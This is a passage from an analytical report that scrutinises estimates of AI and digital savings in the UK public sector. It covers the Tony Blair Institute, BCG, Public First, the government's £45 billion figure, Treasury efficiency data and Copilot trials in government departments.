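The institute counted only part of the saved time as a financial saving. It left out 2.3 million workers in professions with severe shortages, such as nurses, doctors, care workers and science teachers, and assumed that AI would let them work less unpaid overtime. This reduced the saving from a fifth of staff time to a sixth. A sixth of the £240 billion wage bill is about £40 billion, close to the institute's figure of £41 billion a year.

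It then subtracted the costs of data systems, specialist staff, technology, training and redundancy payments. It put these at about £4 billion a year in the parliament that began in 2024 and £7 billion a year in the next. Running costs would eventually settle at about £4 billion a year, leaving a net saving of £37 billion. The institute estimated that the benefits over the whole programme would be nine times the costs.

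This estimate is more useful than RAND's gross figure of $81 billion for electronic records because it includes costs. But the 9:1 ratio describes a programme that has already spread across the public sector. The institute expected a ratio of only 1.8:1 after five years. At £4 billion a year, costs by then would total £20 billion, with benefits of about £35 billion and a net gain of about £15 billion.

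The Tony Blair Institute reported that the net benefits were only somewhat sensitive to the cost and speed of the rollout. They are much more sensitive to how much time AI saves, which GPT-4 estimated. If AI saved half as much time as GPT-4 estimated, at the same cost, the benefits over the first five years would be about £18 billion, less than the £20 billion spent. The long-run saving would fall from £37 billion to about £17 billion a year.

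To save the £41 billion, ministers would have to cut the workforce by about a million people. The institute said ministers could instead use the time saved to improve services. It calculated that if they chose the cuts, the programme could lower public debt by 27 percentage points of GDP by 2050.

Unlike many estimates of potential, the institute's forecast included dates. It expected savings of £10 billion a year by the end of the parliament elected in 2024 (2029 at the latest) and £34 billion a year by the end of the next, as Dunton (2024) reported in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*. The institute called its timetable ambitious, and noted that government IT projects take nearly four years on average even though most are much narrower. Public sector employment had risen to 6.21 million by June 2026, so the forecast savings had not yet led to a smaller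 workforce.

### Can an AI model judge what AI can do?

Critics quickly noticed that an AI model had produced most of the estimate. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared the method to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in an article reprinted by the Taipei Times (2024) that O*NET describes American jobs, often vaguely, and that the NHS is organised very differently. Because GPT-4 worked in several steps, an error in one could carry over into the next.

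The institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". Its researchers wrote a rubric for judging tasks and refined it on about 200 of them. They compared GPT-4's answers on these tasks with expert assessments and published experiments before applying the rubric to the rest. They also argued that a language model works as a kind of "wisdom of the crowd", because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Tony Blair said that such figures have no definitive precision.

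The reply shows that the ratings were checked, but the checks were thin. The institute checked 200 tasks, about 1% of the total. It also compared its estimates for two professions with an experiment on similar work. Its estimated time savings, 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project management specialists, were close to the measured result. But the experiment timed only selected tasks, while the estimates cover whole jobs. If AI cuts the time for a task by 25% and such tasks fill half the working week, the worker saves 12.5% of the week. The comparison also doesn't show whether the ratings for receptionists or prison officers are right.

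The crowd argument is weaker still. A crowd's average is accurate when its members make independent mistakes. Much of what people had written about AI at work by 2024 was speculation or marketing, so a model trained on it may make the same optimistic mistake thousands of times.

Human raters might not have done much better, though. Dallas Card argues in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that the question itself is the problem. An expert can be fairly confident that AI alone won't fit new tumblers into a lock, but it is much harder to say whether AI can "do" a task such as compiling and analysing drainage data for an environmental report. Some software already helps with that work, and better software would change what the work involves. Card also criticised the institute for giving too little detail for anyone to replicate its ratings. That seems the more serious failing, because other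 researchers could have found and corrected bad ratings if the institute had published them all.

Converting the savings by swapping an hour of staff time for an hour of software also leaves out how a new tool changes people's behaviour. Parker points out in *Harder, better, faster, stronger* that staff may defer to the tool or ignore it, and that citizens who stop trusting a service may create extra demand elsewhere. Parker similarly criticises a 2023 estimate by the government's Central Digital and Data Office that almost a third of civil service tasks could be automated, because the office did not examine feasibility or cost.

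The institute does not sell AI, but it has links to people who do. Olson, citing *The Times*, reported that Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, had pledged it $375 million. Oracle has contracts with the NHS. An institute spokesman said that Blair was not recommending Oracle to the government. The institute wrote *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), its plan for introducing AI across government, with Faculty, a company that sells AI services. These links are another reason to want the ratings published.

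Other researchers have tried to start from better data. A report by the Alan Turing Institute, the ONS and the Department for Transport used a survey of how British public sector staff spend their time. It estimated that generative AI could support about 41% of that time, according to Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. This is close to the Tony Blair Institute's figure of more than 40% of tasks, but both figures measure exposure, which is easier to estimate than time saved. Supporting a task may save half the time it takes or almost none. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted an approach that could test the time savings, by having a representative sample of British workers attempt tasks drawn from O*NET under controlled conditions.

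### BCG's formula

In June 2026 BCG published a model of what AI could add to the British economy. Its calculation for each sector is short enough to write on one line, as BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* shows:

ΔTFP = μ × β × ΔA

- **ΔTFP** is the sector's gain in total factor productivity, which means output for a given amount of labour and equipment combined.
- **μ** (mu) is the productivity uplift, the percentage by which a worker produces more when using AI on suitable tasks.
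- **β** (beta) is task exposure, the share of the sector's work that AI can affect.
- **ΔA** is the change in adoption, the rise in the share of organisations that use AI.

To estimate μ, BCG reviewed more than 175 sources, including randomised trials and its own client projects, and kept 90 results. Where a sector had no strong evidence, BCG used 15%, the average of 15 results for common office work such as email and scheduling. Those results ranged from 2.5% to 45.9%.

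BCG bases β on work by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, which sorted occupations into four tiers of exposure to generative AI. BCG adds up the exposure scores of workers in the more exposed tiers and divides by the total number of workers in the sector. If 40 of 100 workers are in exposed occupations and their average score is 0.5, β is 0.20.

For ΔA, BCG assumed that adoption would follow the same path as internet adoption among British businesses. Adoption would rise from 8% in 2026 to about 76% in 2036, an increase of 68 percentage points.

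Public administration is one of six sectors that BCG considers exposed enough to gain from deep adoption, which means AI tools built for the sector and integrated into redesigned work. Using the baseline uplift and an illustrative β of 0.20, the gain would be 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.68, or about 2.0% after ten years. Changing the inputs has these effects:

| Change to the inputs | μ | β | ΔA | Gain after ten years |
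|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.20 | 68 points | 2.0% |
| Half the uplift | 7.5% | 0.20 | 68 points | 1.0% |
| Half the exposure | 15% | 0.10 | 68 points | 1.0% |
| Half the rise in adoption | 15% | 0.20 | 34 points | 1.0% |
| Adoption reaches 38% instead of 76% | 15% | 0.20 | 30 points | 0.9% |
| Uplift, exposure and rise in adoption all halved | 7.5% | 0.10 | 34 points | 0.3% |

Because the three inputs are multiplied together, modest overestimates of each one compound. Halving all three cuts the forecast gain to an eighth. In BCG's office evidence, the uplift μ ranges from 2.5%, which would give a gain of 0.3%, to 45.9%, which would give 6.2%.

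BCG's estimate also depends on its starting level of adoption, 8%, which is the share of firms that use machine learning to process data. In the same survey, about 35% of firms used AI of any kind, and starting from there would shrink the increase in adoption to 41 points and the gain to 1.2%. BCG chose the narrower definition because it better reflects AI that firms have built into their operations. That is reasonable for deep adoption, but BCG also uses the 8% in its scenario for off-the-shelf writing and email tools, which many of the 35% presumably already have.

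BCG adds the sectors together and divides the total by 0.57, the share of income that goes to labour in work exposed to AI, to convert it into labour productivity, or output per worker. The 2.0% total becomes 3.6% with this figure, but would be 3.0% with the more conventional 0.67.

In *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right*, Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues (2026) estimate that off-the-shelf tools would add about £400 billion to GDP in total over ten years, and that deep adoption in 12 sectors would add about £1 trillion. They describe the off-the-shelf scenario as covering three of the four exposure tiers, but it covers only two in the methodology. The number of tiers affects β, so an outsider trying to reproduce the £400 billion would first have to find out which is right.

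BCG calls its estimates conservative, as RAND and PwC did theirs. This is partly justified, because BCG counted only what AI could already do and AI is improving fast. But when a source gave a range of gains, BCG used the top figure, and it assumed that workers put every minute they save to productive use. BCG, which sells AI projects, states that its model is "not a GDP forecast" and shows what the economy could gain if firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted the internet, although the title mentions only the trillion pounds. Ruparel and colleagues also acknowledge that British data do not yet show a clear link between AI use and productivity growth.

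Part of any gain in public administration could also never appear in GDP, because of how the ONS measures output there.

### Why similar formulas give small and large answers

The economist Daron Acemoglu used much the same approach for the United States in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and forecast a gain in total factor productivity of no more than 0.66% over ten years. He started with about 20% of tasks exposed to AI, as in the example above, but expected employers to find AI worth using on only 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimated that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%.

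BCG's uplift of 15% is almost the same as Acemoglu's 14%, but BCG expects adoption to rise by 68 points, about three times Acemoglu's 23%, so its formula gives 2.0% for the same exposure. According to BCG, other studies apply an uplift of 30% to every sector. That would double the result to 4.1%, about six times Acemoglu's figure, with the same assumptions about which tasks AI can do.

AI systems have become far more capable since 2024, so Acemoglu's 23% may now be too low. But earlier forecasts for electronic records and online services went wrong mostly because they misjudged adoption and how organisations would use the technology, and task ratings provide no evidence on either.

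The same comparison shows why the Tony Blair Institute's figure is so large. With full adoption and the illustrative exposure of 0.20, BCG's baseline of a 15% rise in output gives a gain of 3%, while the institute forecast savings of a fifth of all staff time. The institute's exposure figure was about twice as high, partly because it included robots and sensors. It also assumed a larger effect on each exposed task, with AI cutting the time needed by about half.

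### Public First's £38 billion

Public First started with working-time diaries that public sector staff had kept for the ONS, which are a better starting point than American job descriptions. Its *AI & the Public Sector* (2024) estimated that generative AI could free 15.0% of daily work if governments used it for records, basic administration and data. The widely reported "third" of public sector work is the report's 33.6% estimate for an advanced stage, when AI would also help with training, research, project management and meetings.

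Public First assumed that full adoption would take ten years, until 2034, and that the public sector would have to move quickly to manage it. Its own polling suggested adoption would be slower. Only 12% of public administration leaders said they had already deployed AI significantly, and 47% of respondents expected their institution to adopt AI more slowly than technologies such as the cloud or social media.

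The report describes the £38 billion in one place as "saved from the public purse" and in another as money that could be freed for use elsewhere. The second description fits the rest of the analysis better. Public First expected AI to support 56% of public sector jobs and leave 38% largely unaffected, with only 6% of workers moving to other duties. It forecast that demand for public sector staff would grow by about 6.6% over ten years even with AI. It calculated that the time saved could instead provide 3.7 million more GP appointments a week or the equivalent of 164,000 more police officers. A budget that included both the money and the appointments would count the same hours twice.

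Public First has also published a figure a third as large. OpenUK's *The Future of Public Services* (2024) cites research by the firm from the same year, which found that AI could save the public sector over £12 billion by 2030. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the lower one covers routine activities and administration, but a minister could quote either as Public First's estimate for 2030.

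The wording also became stronger in Google's summary. One page of the report says AI tools could "augment" up to a third of the time staff spend on daily tasks, while the summary, *AI could be the key to unlocking a more efficient UK public sector*, says AI could "automate" up to a third of tasks.

### How a figure for Google became a government figure

The £400 billion that the British government expected AI to add to the economy by 2030 was also a Public First estimate. Google published it in July 2023, in a report on its own economic impact that it had commissioned from the firm. The report said that AI could create this much value "under the right conditions" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*).

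In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan used the same number, which ministers could then cite as a government figure. Readers of the plan had little reason to connect the number with Google, which sells AI to the businesses and public bodies that the plan urges to adopt it.

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister for AI, asked what evidence supported the £400 billion figure. In a written answer published by the UK Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that it came from the report for Google. He added that the government had since made its own assessment, estimating that AI adoption and investment in data could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth, worth £55–140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion. Narayan called the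 government's figures "hugely uncertain" and did not withdraw the £400 billion figure.

The government's central estimate is less than a third of Google's figure. The true gap may be wider, because the government also counted investment in data. But the government estimated gross value added, the standard measure of what an economy produces, while Public First estimated "value", which may be broader.

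All of these are figures for the whole British economy, not for what the government would save. Public First's £38 billion for the public sector is less than a tenth of its £400 billion for the country. Other recent estimates are closer to the government's. Oliver Wyman's *How UK businesses can scale AI and boost productivity*, from another consultancy, suggests that AI could raise GDP by 2–5% over five to ten years. The estimates are easy to confuse, because two of them share a number and use different periods:

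| Who made the estimate | Gain for the whole UK economy | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, for Google | Over £400 billion | Each year by 2030 |
| British government | £55–140 billion, central estimate £120 billion | In 2030 |
| Oliver Wyman | 2–5% of GDP, or about £46–115 billion a year | After five to ten years |
| Ruparel and colleagues, for BCG | £400 billion to £1 trillion | Total over ten years |

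BCG's £400 billion averages £40 billion a year, while Public First's is £400 billion every year, about 17% of a £2.3 trillion economy. BCG's lowest scenario is about a tenth as large as the figure in Google's report, though someone who saw both headlines could easily think BCG had confirmed that figure.

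## The British government's £45 billion estimate

Ministers' most quoted figure for public services came from their own officials, while their £400 billion figure for the British economy came from a report for Google. The *State of digital government review* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), published in January 2025, estimated that "full potential digitisation" could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, equal to 4–7% of public spending.

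Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the £45 billion a "jackpot for the public sector if we get technology adoption right", as Dunton (2025) reported in *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*. Other statements were less careful about the conditions. The headline of the UK government's press release for the review, *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, omitted both "could" and any mention of productivity benefits. In November 2025 an MP asked Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, how a planned digital identity scheme would save money when employers already checked their workers' documents at their own expense. Murray cited the £45 billion, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The government had announced the scheme after it published the estimate.

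### Who worked it out

The Stack's *HMG sees “£45 billion jackpot” if it gets IT right* reported that Bain & Company, an American consultancy, delivered the review for the government. It would be natural to assume that Bain also calculated the £45 billion, but the government has credited its own staff. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, explained the method to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in a letter of 10 April 2025, which the committee published as *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* (2025). Clark wrote that the estimate came from internal analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, which officials had scaled up across the public sector, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target through tech?*

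The Central Digital and Data Office oversaw digital work across departments and has since merged into the Government Digital Service (GDS), so no supplier appears to have paid for the estimate. But GDS and its parent department were about to negotiate their budgets, which gave officials an interest in a large estimate, as GDS had when it wrote the business cases for Verify. That does not mean they inflated it. The Spending Review of June 2025 gave GDS £1.2 billion, and a senior official told MPs that £20 billion would go into digital work across government, about double the previous amount.

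### What the £45 billion contains

Lord Agnew, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked for the calculation in the House of Lords. Baroness Jones, a technology minister, answered on 1 April 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), that it had three parts:

| Source of the gain | Amount per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying and automating routine work | £36 billion | 78% |
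| Moving services to cheaper online channels | £4 billion | 9% |
| Reducing fraud and error through digital checks | £6 billion | 13% |
| Total | £46 billion | 100% |

Dunton's article gives £10 billion for fraud, which would bring the total to £50 billion. This looks like a mistake, because its subheading gives £10 billion for fraud and online services together. The written answer and Clark's letter both give £6 billion for fraud.

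Fraud reduction is the part most likely to produce cash, although, as in McKinsey's European estimate, it is not a productivity gain.

The £4 billion for online services applies the same kind of estimate as the Cabinet Office's £1.7–1.8 billion in 2012 to the whole public sector. Saving that much would mean eliminating a very large number of phone calls and letters. HM Revenue and Customs handles about 37 million calls a year. If each cost £4.11, as a phone booking did at the driving agency in 2011–12, the total would be about £150 million, less than 4% of the £4 billion. Tax calls are probably longer and more expensive than driving agency bookings, but most of the saving would still have to come from the NHS, councils and other departments.

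The review also contains evidence that putting a service online doesn't end the use of older channels. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency has more than 80% of its services online and still processes 45,000 items of post a day. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the details into several older systems.

The parts of the sum could also overlap. If the department linked the Pension Credit form to its older systems, the hours saved on retyping could count as automation or as a gain from moving the service online. An estimate that adds the two parts has to assign those hours to one of them. Neither the written answer nor Computer Weekly's account of the letter explains how officials did this.

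### Scaling up from the civil service

The £36 billion for simplifying and automating work is more than three-quarters of the total, so the estimate's reliability depends mainly on this part. Jones called the method a "detailed, bottom-up analysis", but also said that officials had analysed the civil service and scaled the result to the wider public sector, with case studies laid over it. The scaling is a top-down step, because it applies a gain estimated for one group of workers to another.

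That scaling step covers most of the public sector. The civil service employs about 550,000 of roughly 6.2 million public sector workers, so an analysis of civil servants alone would leave out nine in ten. In Computer Weekly's account of Clark's letter, the original analysis also included the NHS and police, which would bring the share covered closer to half. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the total depends more on the scaling if the original analysis covered fewer workers.

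A hypothetical example shows how applying a civil service estimate to the whole public sector can overstate the savings. Suppose the civil service pay bill is £25 billion and officials find that automation could save 20% of it, or £5 billion. If the pay bill for the rest of the public sector is £215 billion, the same rate would save £43 billion there, for a total of £48 billion. But teachers, nurses and police officers spend much of the day with people, so savings on clerical work are a poor guide to savings in their jobs. If the true rate outside the civil service were 8%, the saving there would be about £17 billion and the total about £22 billion, less than half the first estimate, even though the civil service figure was correct.

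According to Clark's letter, officials also estimated that using AI to streamline services could cut current baseline spending by 31%. They put the upper bound for productivity savings at £72 billion a year and described the £36 billion as the lower, conservative estimate.

The baseline cannot be all public spending, because 31% of that would be more than £350 billion. Working backwards gives two candidates:

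- If the 31% produces the £36 billion, the baseline is about £116 billion, or roughly half of the public sector's pay.
- If it produces the £72 billion, the baseline is about £232 billion, which is close to the whole public sector wage bill of £240 billion in 2022–23.

Neither reading is certain. On the second, officials believed that AI could save up to almost a third of all public sector pay, including that of surgeons and soldiers, and halved this to be cautious. The Tony Blair Institute had estimated the time saved at a fifth.

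The 31% may come from the same office's 2023 estimate that almost a third of civil service tasks could be automated, or the similarity may be a coincidence. If officials did equate a third of tasks with a third of spending, they assumed that automated tasks would take no staff time, even to check the results.

The upper bound probably explains the review's range of 4–7%. The three parts add up to £46 billion with the lower productivity figure and £82 billion with the upper one, or about 4% and 7% of the roughly £1.17 trillion that the British state spends in a year. The headline £45 billion is therefore the bottom of the government's range, and ministers could have quoted a number nearly twice as high. Officials had no measured result to support either end of the range.

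### No date and no cost

Clark wrote that the government expected the savings "over the long term", with no specific timeframe. The government also did not know the cost. Jones said the work would need "substantial, bespoke investment", which officials were trying to estimate for the areas with the largest opportunities. Clark wrote that more work with departments was necessary.

The Tony Blair Institute had published both dates and costs six months before the review. The review gives only one rough indication of what the government's version might cost. Public bodies spent about £26 billion on technology in 2023, around 30% less than comparable organisations. Closing that gap would cost about £11 billion more a year, a quarter of the £45 billion. Full digitisation could cost less than that, or it could cost more because some of the oldest systems have no money for repair.

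The review also suggests that a cautious forecaster would lower the estimate to allow for failure. Only 9% of the government's major technology programmes had the top rating for likely success, and technology programmes were 60% more likely than other programmes to have the lowest rating.

A peer then asked for a breakdown by department, the split between cash-releasing and non-cash-releasing savings, and the investment required. The answer of 14 May 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), provided none of these. The government said that the estimate was meant to show "the value at stake" and that any department that wanted to realise part of it would have to do its own appraisal. Six weeks earlier, Jones had said that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits would be cashable.

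The £45 billion is an estimate of potential benefits, and the government's written answers describe it that way. The Treasury left it out of the 2025 Spending Review for this reason, calling it a long-term estimate, according to Parallel Parliament.

Most of the potential saving is also staff time. At an average of £40,000 a post, saving £36 billion in cash would mean cutting about 900,000 public sector jobs, slightly more than the 861,000 in Deloitte's 2016 forecast. According to the technology site Fudzilla, Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told MPs that most government spending goes on salaries or infrastructure, and that the £45 billion would be very difficult to achieve without serious plans to cut headcount or capital spending. The government has no plan for cuts on that scale. Murray told MPs that money saved through technology could go back into public services, which is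 a reasonable aim but would leave total spending unchanged.

### A "perfectly good" method and a guess

The best defence of the estimate came from Laura Gilbert, who had set up the Incubator for AI, the government team that builds AI tools for public services, and left in January 2025. Gilbert had seen the method behind some of the numbers and, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 25 March, called it "perfectly good". Gilbert considered the result a reasonable guess, "but of course it is a guess", because the savings are hard to measure. Several organisations, one of them inside government, had arrived at roughly the same figure.

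The Tony Blair Institute's estimate of £41 billion and Public First's estimate of £38 billion, produced for Google, are close to the government's £45 billion, but they support it less than they seem to. Like the government, both forecasters rated tasks and multiplied the result by pay, so all three estimates could share the same mistakes. Gilbert had also moved to a programme on AI for government that the Tony Blair Institute runs jointly with the Ellison Institute of Technology, and was still advising the technology department one day a week.

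Gilbert's account of what the £45 billion contains is more useful. Some of it is large, easy gains that don't depend on replacing old systems. Much of the rest is a "long tail" of small projects, each of which might take 18 months to save 1%. Suppose ten specialists who each cost £70,000 a year spend 18 months on a service with a budget of £20 million. The work costs just over £1 million and a 1% saving is worth £200,000 a year, so the project takes more than five years to pay back. The specialists could also have spent those 18 months on something better. An estimate of potential savings counts the full £200,000, even though a sensible manager might never approve the project.

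Gilbert therefore doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been delivered, and instead wanted a list of 15 to 25 specific things the government would do, with an evaluation of what each would achieve. An auditor could check each item separately.

Richard Pope, the first product manager of GOV.UK and now a consultant, told the same session that it was hard to put a paper service online without saving money. But Pope said projects that started from a savings target tended to produce services that didn't work well for the public, and that Universal Credit had shown it was better to start small and expand. Pope also worried that ministers had made AI synonymous with savings. A new planning system for councils had saved a lot of staff time because its designers had built it around the officials who used it, and Pope did not think it contained any AI.

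Pope's claim about savings is too generous, because many of GDS's redesigned services had development costs above their expected benefits. The record better supports the advice to start small.

### The Commons committee's criticism

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, welcomed Clark's letter but objected that the estimate had no timeframe and relied partly on "extrapolations and assumptions". The committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) named hype as one of four barriers to digital government, alongside old systems, dependence on a few suppliers and dependence on foreign technology. Its example of hype was the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving".

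The committee criticised the estimate's effects as well as its accuracy. MPs thought that such projections weaken the government's case, confuse and demoralise civil servants, and teach them that over-optimism will be rewarded. The last effect is the most serious for anyone who uses forecasts, because it makes later forecasts more optimistic. An official who offers a minister a saving of £50 million with good evidence may lose funding to a colleague who offers £500 million with none.

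The committee also wanted a way to tell whether the programme was working. In November 2025 Emily Middleton, the official in charge of designing the new digital centre, had told MPs that her team was preparing measures such as how many people completed a service online and how much each transaction cost. The review had listed the lack of consistent measures as a root cause of poor results. When the government published its roadmap, the committee found no overarching metrics in it for judging delivery.

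In its October 2026 reply, the government said it could not publish annual figures for what departments and public bodies spend on digital transformation because its financial systems do not allow it, and that it would consider how to improve this "over time", according to the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The committee's summary of the reply does not mention the government defending or withdrawing the £45 billion estimate. By then the government had abolished the technology department, which Onwurah said raised further doubts about who was responsible for digital change.

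A missing spending figure seriously weakens the estimate. Even if departments recorded all the time and money that new technology saved, nobody could calculate the net saving without knowing what the technology cost.

### What departments reported for 2025–26

On 21 October 2026, the day before the committee published its account of that reply, the Treasury released departments' results for the first full financial year after the review. In HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), departments reported £16.4 billion of efficiencies and savings, or 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets, against a target of 2%. The NHS contributed most to the amount above the target.

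The Treasury's 4.1% falls within the review's range of 4–7%, but this is not evidence that the forecast was coming true, because the two percentages measure different things. The review's range covers gains from digital technology as a share of all public spending, while the Treasury's figure covers savings of every kind, including £42 million from tighter central control of government marketing.

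Of the £16.4 billion, £7.2 billion was "savings", the Treasury's term for planned spending that did not happen for reasons other than efficiency, such as lower demand, a change of policy or a cancelled project. The other £9.2 billion was efficiencies, which means the same or better service for less money, or more service for the same money. The Treasury divided the efficiencies into six categories:

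| Category | What it covers | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and service redesign | Simpler processes, prevention, digital process redesign | £2,590 million | 28.2% |
| Other | Efficiencies that bodies did not break down, about 80% from NHS England | £2,398 million | 26.1% |
| Workforce and organisation | Fewer staff, pay restraint, higher productivity | £1,934 million | 21.0% |
| Markets and competition | Better contracts and prices | £1,364 million | 14.8% |
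| Estates and condition | Cheaper or better-used property | £539 million | 5.9% |
| Technology and digital transformation | Automation, online services, closing old systems | £366 million | 4.0% |

The £366 million for technology is 0.8% of £45 billion, but this is not a realisation rate, because it compares one year's result with an estimate for a distant year when digitisation is complete. To reach £45 billion in ten years, the public sector would have to add £4.5 billion of lasting gains every year, about twelve times what departments recorded under technology in 2025–26. Gains from new systems usually start slowly, so a low first year does not prove that the total cannot be reached.

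Some digital savings are also recorded under other categories. A hospital trust that replaces paper referrals with online ones could report the gain as service redesign, and a department that needs fewer caseworkers because software reads the applications could report it under workforce. Most of the "Other" category is a single NHS total that could include any kind of saving. Even if digital technology had produced every pound in these three categories, the total including the £366 million would be £7.3 billion, or 16% of £45 billion. The true share for that year is therefore between 0.8% and 16%, and probably much nearer 0.8%, because the three categories also contain pay restraint, preventive healthcare and ordinary reorganisation.

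Other differences make the Treasury's figures look small beside the estimate. The figures cover departments' day-to-day budgets, so they leave out much of what councils do and would miss most reductions in benefit fraud, because benefits are paid from a separate part of public spending. They include only efficiencies that departments can express in money, whereas the £45 billion includes freed staff time. The cost of achieving each efficiency is also deducted from the Treasury's figures but not from the £45 billion.

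One difference, that departments supplied the data themselves, could work in the opposite direction. The Treasury checked the data with departments' finance teams, but the National Audit Office did not audit it. Each department also had to estimate what it would have spent without the change, and a higher estimate makes the reported efficiency larger. Auditors had found mistakes in GDS's self-reported savings a decade earlier.

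In one of the release's examples of technology gains, the tax authority saved £26 million by cutting software licences and hosting and closing old systems. The gain came from cheaper IT, with no claim that tax officials worked faster. In another, the Department for Work and Pensions saved £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people phoned. This is the kind of gain included in the £4 billion for online channels, and equals 0.6% of it.

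The technology department itself reported £12 million of efficiencies. It had committed to £32 million a year by 2028–29, which Onwurah calculated was less than 0.5% of its budget, according to a UK Parliament committee transcript. Much of that budget pays for scientific research, which has less administration to automate, but the contrast with 4–7% for the whole public sector is still awkward.

The Treasury published totals by department and by category but did not break down each category by department, so readers cannot tell which departments produced the £366 million. Its four worked examples add up to £94 million, about 1% of all efficiencies. The Institute for Government has asked for the level of detail that the previous government gave. The Treasury described the release as a one-off. From 2026–27, each large department will report its efficiencies in its own annual accounts, so anyone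 who wants next year's total for technology will have to add up the departments' figures.

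## Minutes saved by AI assistants: trials in government offices

Trials can show what an official gains from an AI assistant, whereas the £366 million that British departments reported for technology in 2025–26 covers everything from cheaper hosting to better websites. Forecasters increasingly rely on trials. BCG, for instance, took the productivity uplift in its model partly from published experiments.

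Several governments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and answers questions about a user's own files. The trials differ mainly in how they measured time, which greatly affects the results.

### The 26 minutes

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest British trial. Twelve organisations, including HMRC and the Home Office, gave licences to 20,000 staff from October to December 2024. Near the end, GDS surveyed users, and 7,115 answered. It asked how much time Copilot saved them each day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the midpoint of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes and averaged the answers.

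Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which GDS converted into 13 working days a year. More than a third reported saving over half an hour, while 17% noticed no clear saving. 82% said they would not want to go back to working without the tool.

The trial had no comparison group, and nobody timed any work. GDS said the savings were self-reported and advised reading them alongside research on the practical value of such figures.

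The people who answered the survey were probably keener users than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot, while Microsoft's usage data showed about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures cover different periods, but the gap suggests the survey missed many people who gained little. If the 12,885 staff who didn't answer saved half as much as those who did, the average for all 20,000 would be about 18 minutes.

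### Diaries and timed tasks at the Department for Business and Trade

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely at its results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The pilot covered 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. The department asked all of them to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries, 82% from volunteers.

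The diaries, unlike GDS's survey question, accounted for Copilot output that users discarded and for tasks they did only because they had Copilot. The evaluators counted time spent on either as lost. For example, if someone spent 20 minutes generating a picture for a briefing that would otherwise have had none, and guessed that drawing it would have taken 90 minutes, the raw diary would show 70 minutes saved and the corrected one would show 20 minutes lost.

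These corrections cut the average saving per task from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents showed the largest saving after the corrections, at 1.3 hours, down from 1.5.

The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks, and an analyst who didn't know which group had produced each piece of work marked it out of five:

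| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Quality with Copilot | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 3 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1 | 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With eleven people, one slow reader could produce a gap of this size, and the department treated the timings only as a supplement to the diaries. The timings still conflict with the diaries in both directions. Diarists thought Copilot saved time on data analysis, but in the timed test its users were slower and did worse work. Diarists reported no saving on slides, but in the test Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, though their slides were much less accurate.

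The department "did not find robust evidence" that time savings were leading to higher productivity. It had not made this a key aim and had collected little data on it, so the finding is not evidence that Copilot failed. However, colleagues without licences said they had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had them. Usage was also light, with licence holders averaging 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or just over one a day. For the average holder to save 26 minutes a day, each action would have to save about 23 minutes, which is plausible for a long report but not for an email.

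### A comparison group at the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) also surveyed people who didn't have the tool. The department had given licences to 3,549 head office staff, and none to staff in Jobcentres. It compared answers from 1,716 of the users with answers from 2,535 non-users in similar grades and business areas. It then used statistical regression to estimate Copilot's effect while holding constant other factors such as age, grade and type of job.

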